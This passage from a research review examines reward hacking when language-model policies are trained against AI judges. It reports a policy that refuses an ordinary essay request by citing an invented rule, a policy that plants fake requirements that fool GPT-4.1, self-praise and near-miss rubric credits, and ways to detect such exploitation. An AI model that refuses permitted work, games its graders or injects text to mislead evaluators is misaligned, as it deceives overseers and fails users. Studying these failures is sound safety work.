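Training against the weakest judges destroyed most of the smaller policy's ability, while the judges accepted practically every answer. Accuracy held steady with the strongest judges, but the policy still learned to get more wrong answers accepted.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the policies were too small, or the training too short, to learn anything. Wang tested this by repeating the training with correct labels as the reward. The larger policy gained 0.054 on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096, so the judges' rewards do seem to have prevented some improvement. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which is within the margin of error. For that policy, the judges' rewards clearly caused the fall from 33% to 2%, but it is unclear whether they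 caused the lack of improvement.

A developer watching accuracy on the training problems would have got a much better impression. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the smaller policy's accuracy there rose from 23% to 47%. But those answers were randomly sampled, and at first many of them were worse than the policy's most probable answer. Training mostly concentrated the samples on answers the policy already favored. After 50 steps with Qwen2.5-3B as judge, the larger policy's sampled answers to the held-out problems were 23 percentage points more accurate, but its accuracy without random sampling had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The same gap appeared early in the runs with correct labels, so a rise in sampled accuracy is weak evidence that the judge is working.

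### Empty answers and plausible wrong ones

The wrong answers in Wang's study were very different from "Thought Process:". In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the study, accepted this solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

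Wang read 220 accepted answers that the automatic labels counted as wrong. In 127, the solution followed the wrong plan, for example by leaving out a step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a number or a relationship in the problem. None was a master key, and in nearly every pair the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. Checking for a sudden change in length, which revealed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported, would not have caught these errors.

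The difference probably comes from whether the judge has a reference answer. A judge with a reference can reject the answer 31 by comparing it with 41, so most fluent mistakes get no reward, and the policy is wrongly rewarded only if it comes across a string that disrupts the comparison. Without a reference, the judge wrongly accepts answers that the policy is already writing. In the first ten steps with Qwen2.5-1.5B as judge, about 78% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong. The judge initially accepted 45% of wrong answers, so roughly 22 of the 64 responses in each step were false positives. That is far more false positives than in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, although they cover many kinds of mistake rather than one repeated string.

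That may be why the exploitation came so much sooner. The smaller policy was halfway to having every wrong answer accepted after about 19 steps, or 1,200 graded responses. Huang and colleagues' policy produced about 3.7 million, roughly 3,000 times as many, before its reward jumped at step 450. The models and training settings differed too much for an exact comparison.

Changing judges may also help less against plausible mistakes than against empty strings, since judges, even recent ones, differ greatly in which empty strings they accept. In Zhou's study, a Llama judge not used in training accepted 57% of the trained policy's wrong answers, up from 48% before training. Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Wang found that mistakes carried over less to other judges. Those that fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B were hardly more likely than before to fool a Llama judge, while those that fooled the two larger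 Qwen judges carried over in part. Perhaps a better judge leaves only the mistakes that would mislead most judges.

### Capability gap or judge quality

One explanation of these results is the capability gap, meaning how far the judge is ahead of or behind the policy. The other is the judge's own quality, meaning its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the gap explains the results, a judge that was safe for one policy can become unsafe as the policy improves, and a developer who uses last year's model to train this year's should expect problems. If the judge's quality explains them, the same judge should stay about as safe as it was.

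Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take the gap view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). In their baseline runs, a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without a reference. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

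Unlike Wang's policies, this one improved at first. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training with the answer key, and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to insert commentary that imitated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

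Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. This result fits both explanations equally well, because weakening the judge lowers its quality and also widens the gap between it and the policy. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the policy as well.

Wang did this with two policies. He measured the judge's lead as

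$$g = \log\frac{A}{1-A} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $A$ is the judge's AUC and $a$ is the policy's starting accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and Qwen2.5-7B had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If the gap set the pace, the first pair should have held out at least as long as the second. Instead, it reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second pair, and its final depth was twice as great. A second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance came out the same way, at 19 steps and 37.

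Across all 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply. Depth correlated more weakly with the gap, at −0.30, and that interval includes zero.

Twelve pairs are still too few to rule out the gap explanation. The second term in the formula is constant for any one policy, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the explanations, and those policies may differ in other relevant ways. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and is probably too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies. Each pair also had only two to four runs.

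The study also included no judge clearly weaker than its policy, which is the case that matters most to the gap explanation. The closest was Qwen3-0.6B, which had fewer parameters than the larger policy but solved almost as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). The policy exploited it about as deeply as it exploited Qwen2.5-1.5B, but both depths were above 0.96, so there was almost no room for a difference.

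Some evidence from other tasks suggests that judge quality matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploitation of the same weak judge grew about as much as it had with their original policy. Gupta and Joshi summarize coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

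But a judge's quality is hard to measure in advance. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B both had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers, yet their depths were 0.67 and 0.82. Across model families, size predicts depth no better, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths from 0.37 to 0.85. Like an agreement rate, the AUC is measured on ordinary answers, so it may not reflect weaknesses such as those of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

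Seeing a plausible solution can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer even when it could solve the problem itself. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of the GSM8K problems without seeing the policy's answers, but it accepted 91% of the trained policy's wrong answers when it saw them. Telling it to recompute the answer left the false-positive rate at 72% on a smaller sample. Making it write down its own answer before comparing reduced the rate to 1.2%.

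Existing results suggest that judge quality is the main factor in how well training works when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. It is unclear whether this holds when the policy is more capable than the judge, because a better policy makes fewer mistakes but may make ones that are harder to spot. Settling this would require training several policies of increasing strength against a single judge from the same family, including some that can solve problems well beyond the judge's ability.

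## Training against judges of open-ended quality

In the mathematics experiments, researchers could check the policy against an answer key, but on open-ended tasks they have to use another judge, usually a stronger one. If that judge makes the same mistakes as the training judge, a policy that exploits those mistakes will appear to have improved.

### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring provides a better reward. They had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to write out gpt-oss-120b's reasoning first, and were then trained with reinforcement learning, which mostly fixed badly formatted replies. The researchers trained three small policies for up to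 1,200 steps, each against a single judge, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary answers, the usual test of a judge, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.417 to 0.878. But for every policy trained against a judge that scored immediately, the training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores peaked higher and fell later. Adding a KL penalty, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, did not prevent the fall.

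The table compares judges that Liu and colleagues trained in different ways:

| Training judge | Alpha with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.851 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.860 | Low |
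| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | High |

Alpha did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest alpha in the table led to low scores, and the two 4B judges had almost the same alpha but opposite results. Unlike the others, the successful judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning on average led to earlier and more severe exploitation than one that wrote about 200, and neither did as well as the judge that wrote about 980.

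### A refusal that scored nine out of nine

The high scores went to poor answers. After 1,100 steps against the 4B reasoning judge, the Llama 3.1 8B policy refused a request for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then printed an end-of-response marker and added that the refusal was correct and well explained. Below that, it quoted the supposed rule, which banned essays, texts of a given length and advice about habits.

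No such rule existed, but gpt-oss-120b gave the response a 9. In its reasoning, the judge treated the rule as real and concluded that the response contained nothing adversarial, even though its prompt told it to look for adversarial content and treat it as very poor. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judge's prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

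"High" in the table therefore means that the policy had learned to exploit two judges at once. A likely explanation is that a judge that scores immediately makes many mistakes that gpt-oss-120b doesn't, so exploiting them lowers gpt-oss-120b's scores. A judge that has copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning makes fewer such mistakes, and more of its mistakes are shared with gpt-oss-120b. These shared mistakes also seem harder to find, since gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

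This makes Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning judges train stronger policies hard to accept at face value. The conclusion holds for gpt-oss-120b's scores, but the original model would have better served a user who asked for an essay. The result also shows that training can produce elaborate attacks. People designed the constant reply that beat AlpacaEval in 2024, which also imitated the judge's prompt, whereas this policy learned from the reward alone and never saw the judge's prompt.

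### Transfer to another judge

The refusals also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for 500 hard prompts, mostly in software and mathematics. Liu and colleagues entered the policy described above, along with another Llama policy trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The scores include the benchmark's correction for style:

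| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy trained against the single-score judge did much worse on the hard prompts. The baseline is stronger on those prompts, and the benchmark has GPT-4.1 write its own answer to each one before comparing the others, which may make a refusal look worse.

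The pairwise policy got around that safeguard. When asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video every ten seconds, it wrote a script and then restated the user's request, adding that the answer must have two particular headings, contain exactly the script above and end with the word "done". GPT-4.1 treated these conditions as part of the user's request. It copied the policy's script as its own answer, then marked o3-mini down for using different code and leaving out the headings. Without the style correction, this policy won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts.

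Both judges mistook statements inside the answer for facts about the task. gpt-oss-120b accepted an invented rule, and GPT-4.1 accepted invented requirements. GPT-4.1 had a different prompt and compared answers, whereas the first policy's training judge scored them one at a time, so the weakness isn't limited to one judge or one way of asking for a verdict. A developer who checks a policy with a second judge could easily be falsely reassured. But both judges come from OpenAI, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the same text would fool a judge from another developer. The transfer also depended on the policy, since the two Qwen policies reached different levels on the benchmark.

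The transfer between judges is mainly evidence about the judges, because a text that misleads two judges will do so regardless of why the policy wrote it. It doesn't establish that the policy has learned to pursue high scores from any judge. The policy may have some general representation of what graders reward, or it may only have acquired a habit of refusing, inventing a rule and praising the refusal, because that sequence earned rewards during training. The uniformity of the 100 outputs is weak evidence for a habit.

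If the prompt said that the grader gives refusals a zero, a policy that pursues scores should start writing essays, while one with a fixed habit of refusing should continue to refuse. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so it is still unclear which explanation is correct.

### Judge errors on a rubric

With a single overall score, it is hard to say what the judge got wrong. Rubrics make this easier because another judge can check each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of their three-model panel, using answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are shares of all the criteria graded:

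| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | FP, medicine | FP, science | FN, medicine | FN, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

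The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the rubric weight in medicine and 30% in science. If the policy met about the same shares of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini marked roughly 14% of the unmet criteria as met in medicine and 28% in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and trained Qwen2.5-7B against each in both subjects. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and measured how many of these credits were wrong:

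$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's score kept rising, but the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 around the middle of training, then ended at about 0.36. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores stayed close together and the rate showed no upward trend, ranging from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science.

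The rise in the exploitation rate is a little hard to interpret, because the rate can also rise when the policy gains deserved credits more slowly. Suppose the policy gains 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones between two checkpoints, for a rate of 40%. If the deserved gains later fall to 20 while the undeserved gains stay at 40, the rate rises to 67%. The growing gap between the two scores is therefore better evidence that errors were accumulating.

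Results were similar on an outside benchmark of 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1. The policy trained against the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. Even the policy trained against the weak judge ended above its starting score, so exploitation in these runs was much milder than the collapse into empty answers in mathematics.

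Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 and 80.1. GPT-4o-mini thus scored four to six points lower on ordinary answers, but it gave about seven times as many wrong credits in training. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, so GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as they did. Some of the 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits that the panel rejected may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

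### Three ways to give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause and got three groups of similar size. The ibuprofen question can illustrate them.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require the answer to mention the risk of bleeding and list the warning signs, and the judge might accept an answer that only mentions the risk. In another 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as stated. If an answer says to be careful with painkillers, the judge could credit it with advising the patient to see a doctor. The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, where the judge accepted a related claim or merely the right topic. An answer that says ibuprofen can upset the stomach might get credit for a criterion about internal bleeding.

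The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and strong judges. These policies produced more and more text that almost met the criteria, and they don't seem to have found one obvious loophole, as the policies that wrote "{" did. These near misses are likely to be harder to notice, because each wrongly given credit looks like an ordinary grading mistake.

### When the rubric is incomplete

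A perfect judge would have prevented all of these errors, but it would still reward flawed answers if the rubric were incomplete. Under the patient's rubric, for example, an answer could warn about bleeding, recommend a doctor, name a safer painkiller and avoid the pitfall, then falsely claim that ibuprofen is harmless if taken with milk and add six paragraphs on the history of aspirin. It would deserve the full score of 1.0, because no criterion mentions false claims or irrelevant material. Judge error is the difference between the training judge's verdicts and correct verdicts on the same rubric. Reducing it can't close the gap that an incomplete rubric leaves between correct verdicts and actual quality.

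To look for this second gap, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained against the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. After ties were set aside, the two methods gave directly opposite verdicts on 70% of prompts, with the rubric favoring the trained policy. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

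| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be free of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers (from 25.6% to 60.4%). The share of the second kind that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

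Adding text is an easy way to meet content criteria, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones, though the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many content criteria the answer met. The rubrics can't account for all of the growth, because answers grew more under the weak judge than under the strong one when the rubrics were the same. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, and science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. The difference is presumably because the weak judge more often gave credit for loosely related text.

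In the comparison without rubrics, a different prompt might have produced a smaller majority for the original model. The judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, and to rate conciseness and relevance separately, both of which penalize padding. No people compared the answers, so it isn't certain that patients or doctors would share the judges' preference. The effect was also milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is on avoiding faults, with the overall rating falling by 0.24.

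Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, got a similar result with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on the same medical rubrics, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the original on only 10.6% of test prompts and 22.1% of HealthBench prompts. When the reward also depended on the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary, these figures rose to 68.0% and 74.1%, and the answers still covered about as much of the rubric.

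The training judge and the rubrics stayed the same, so this is better evidence that the missing penalties caused the decline than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations are. But it isn't fully independent, because Ryu and colleagues reused the same prompt for the comparison without rubrics, and their new reward favors the qualities that the prompt emphasizes.

### Biases added on purpose

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to say why a policy exploits one and not another. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a known bias to an ordinary judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. Another checks for a chosen feature, and answers that have it get an extra 0.5. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see exactly when the bonus starts to drive the reward.

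The experiments covered four features on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The onset in the table is roughly the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both passed a threshold. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in the rest during the first 60 steps, so a value below 1 means the feature tended to appear in worse answers. The last two columns give HealthBench scores for the HealthBench runs and scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct runs.

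| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Score after training | Score without the added bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
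| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a bias is easier to find when its feature is associated with good answers. This fits the covariance formula for GRPO. If good answers tend to have the feature, the rubric score makes it more common even without the bonus, whereas the rubric score works against the bonus if bad answers tend to have it. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83.

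Wang and colleagues say that features with higher odds ratios spread sooner at every bonus size, but their own results with two other bonus sizes undercut this explanation. With a bonus of 0.3, "feel free" had a lower odds ratio than the three-part structure (0.79 compared with 0.88), yet its onset came earlier, at step 133 rather than step 316. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0, where the odds ratios were 0.87 and 0.95 and the onsets were at steps 70 and 262.

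How often the policy already writes the feature may matter more. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why the policy did not exploit the warm closing on VerInstruct or the three-part structure on HealthBench. The planting experiments by Lyu and colleagues are stronger evidence. In a run where they planted nothing, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 samples were worthless responses of the kinds they tracked. CHERRL's features could be tested in the same way, by planting self-praise in the policy before training and seeing whether exploitation starts earlier.

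Policies usually amplified a bias quickly once they had found it. The rate of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every exploited setting except the three-part structure. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to the structure being harder to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with words, closings and self-praise but only 66% of the time with the structure. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 or 1.0 made little difference, and the structure still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. Difficulty is a plausible explanation, but it rests on a single slow feature.

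Self-praise took the longest to appear, emerging only after step 400, and did the most damage. In both datasets, it left the policy well below its starting scores of 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Its low odds ratio may explain both the delay and the damage, since a feature that tends to occur in poor answers spreads slowly, but makes poor answers more common as it spreads. Egashira and colleagues saw similar damage in arithmetic when they rewarded a phrase that tended to appear in wrong answers.

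A benchmark graded by another judge might not have revealed the problem either. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct was much worse at following instructions than the policy trained without the added bias, yet it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5).

### Self-praise without an added bias

A bonus of 0.5 is much larger than most natural biases are likely to be, so CHERRL is better suited to studying how exploitation develops than how often it happens. But self-praise also appears when nobody adds a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions, with Qwen3-32B grading responses against ordinary rubrics. By step 600 of one run, 75.2% of responses contained phrases about their own correctness, length or compliance with the rubric. One question required a derivation in statistical physics. A response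 that described a derivation and included statements that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria got a perfect score of 1.0. In another run, a response that actually wrote out the formulas got 0.648.

When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Qwen3-32B could evidently discount these claims when told what to look for, unlike gpt-oss-120b with the invented rules. Bare claims of quality may be easier to dismiss than a false account of what the user or the platform wants, because the judge can check those claims against the answer.

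The run's starting point seems to have made the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned this policy on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. They had trained another policy on its own answers, with the larger model, again shown the rubric, supplying target probabilities for each next token. At step 600 of reinforcement learning against the same judge, only 1.7% of this second policy's responses contained the phrases, and regrading barely lowered its score, from 0.894 to 0.889. A model that can see a rubric may well include remarks in its answers that they meet the criteria, and a policy trained to copy those answers would learn to include the remarks too. *OPD Before RL* doesn't report how often the larger model's answers contained such remarks, which would help test this explanation.

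## Detecting and reducing exploitation during training

A panel of stronger judges can reveal exploitation, but it is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated their exploitation rate using verdicts from three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper warning signs and for ways to make exploitation less likely.

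### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap compares the policy with the same model when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with and without the rubric in its prompt:

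$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i^{\text{without}} - \ell_i^{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and $\ell_i$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $i$. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with the rubric.

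This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the two runs with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel scored these answers 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science throughout training, well above any score the policies achieved without the rubric. A policy can write text that earns undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini without moving any closer to these answers.

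Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, but any two measures that rise for most of training will be strongly correlated. The timing is better evidence, because in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, although stopping early would have saved little in these runs. For medical policies of three sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best score. Those chosen by the training judge's score were 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. Each configuration had only one training run.

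A more serious limitation is that the gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the medical policy, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the panel, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the original model's answers.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches training logs for exploitation, and tested it in CHERRL, their environment with deliberately biased judges. The agent is given each step's prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not how much of a score came from the added bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that the reward may favor, and measures how common that feature is at steps in between. It then narrows the search to the steps where the feature begins to spread.

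The table compares the agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, with Claude Code, a general coding agent running on Opus 4.7, and with a fixed monitor that reads the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps. The ranges show how the reference onset varies across 12 definitions of when exploitation has begun.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
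| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
| HealthBench, "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| VerInstruct, "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The agent was within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the other, where the three-part structure spread gradually and the onset is hard to define. Wang and colleagues measured cost on four runs, where the agent cost about $0.05 per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

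The agent was better at finding when exploitation began than at identifying its cause. It attributed the warm closings to padding with commentary about the answer. With a different Qwen model, it dated the start of the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described it as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that description would have changed the wrong part of the reward.

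All six logs contained exploitation, so the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate. This is a serious omission because answers also change during training without exploitation, and an agent that looks for changes will probably find some. The general coding agents raised alarms far too early. Claude Code with Opus flagged markdown 180 steps before the reference onset of the three-part structure, and with the smaller Haiku model it flagged growing length 302 steps before the onset of self-praise. Testing the agents on logs from CHERRL runs without the added bias would be an easy way to measure false alarms.

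The added biases also leave fairly obvious traces, such as a repeated phrase. Mahmoud and colleagues found answers that almost meet a criterion, and these near misses would probably be much harder to spot in a log.

### When a second judge makes the same mistakes

The difference between two judges' scores does not include the errors they share. Suppose the training judge gives a policy's answers an average of 0.80 when they deserve 0.40. If the reference evaluator overrates them by three-quarters as much, it gives them 0.70. The developer sees a gap of only 0.10, although the training judge has overrated the answers by 0.40.

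Repeatedly checking against the same evaluator can make this worse. If a developer changes the reward whenever the two scores diverge, the remaining exploits will tend to be those that fool both judges. Liu and colleagues saw a similar result without this intervention, when gpt-oss-120b gave top scores to their policies' refusals that cited an invented rule.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a judge related to the one used in training can understate how much a model's answers get worse. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a Doubao model as the judge, then tested its answers against physician-written criteria not used in training. Another Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both rated the answers lower after training, but the Doubao model's ratings fell less. It passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the criteria before training and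 nearly half afterward.

Evaluators from two other families can still disagree sharply. When the same study compared science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons it decided, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. Adding a third judge would produce a majority but wouldn't show which judge was right.

Human graders could help settle such disagreements, but most human checks of these evaluators used ordinary answers. The experts who graded alongside Mahmoud and colleagues' panel read answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies. For agreement with physicians on existing HealthBench answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on balanced F1 (a measure similar to macro-F1), and the average physician scored 0.65. On criteria about complex responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57.

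Wang and colleagues tested CHERRL's unbiased judge on answers from training runs. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing the judge on training answers is the right approach, but the sample was small, and the average difference doesn't show whether the judge scored exploitative answers in particular too high.

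### Where the remedies intervene

Remedies for exploitation can correct the judge's errors, improve an incomplete or badly constructed rubric, or reduce the pressure that training puts on any one weakness:

| Remedy | What changes | Main problem addressed | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training | Models argue about an answer before the judge decides | Judge error | Mathematics problems with known answers |
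| Protocol-level rubrics | Related criteria earn credit only together | Rubric gaps | Other judges, some using physicians' criteria |
| RubricArmor | Models attack and repair the rubric before training | Rubric gaps | Labeled pairs of answers and downstream benchmarks |
| Rubric Dropout | The reward uses a random subset of criteria at each step | Optimization pressure | A stronger judge |

Language models alone graded the trained policies' answers in the studies of protocol-level rubrics and Rubric Dropout, though physicians wrote some of the grading criteria in both.

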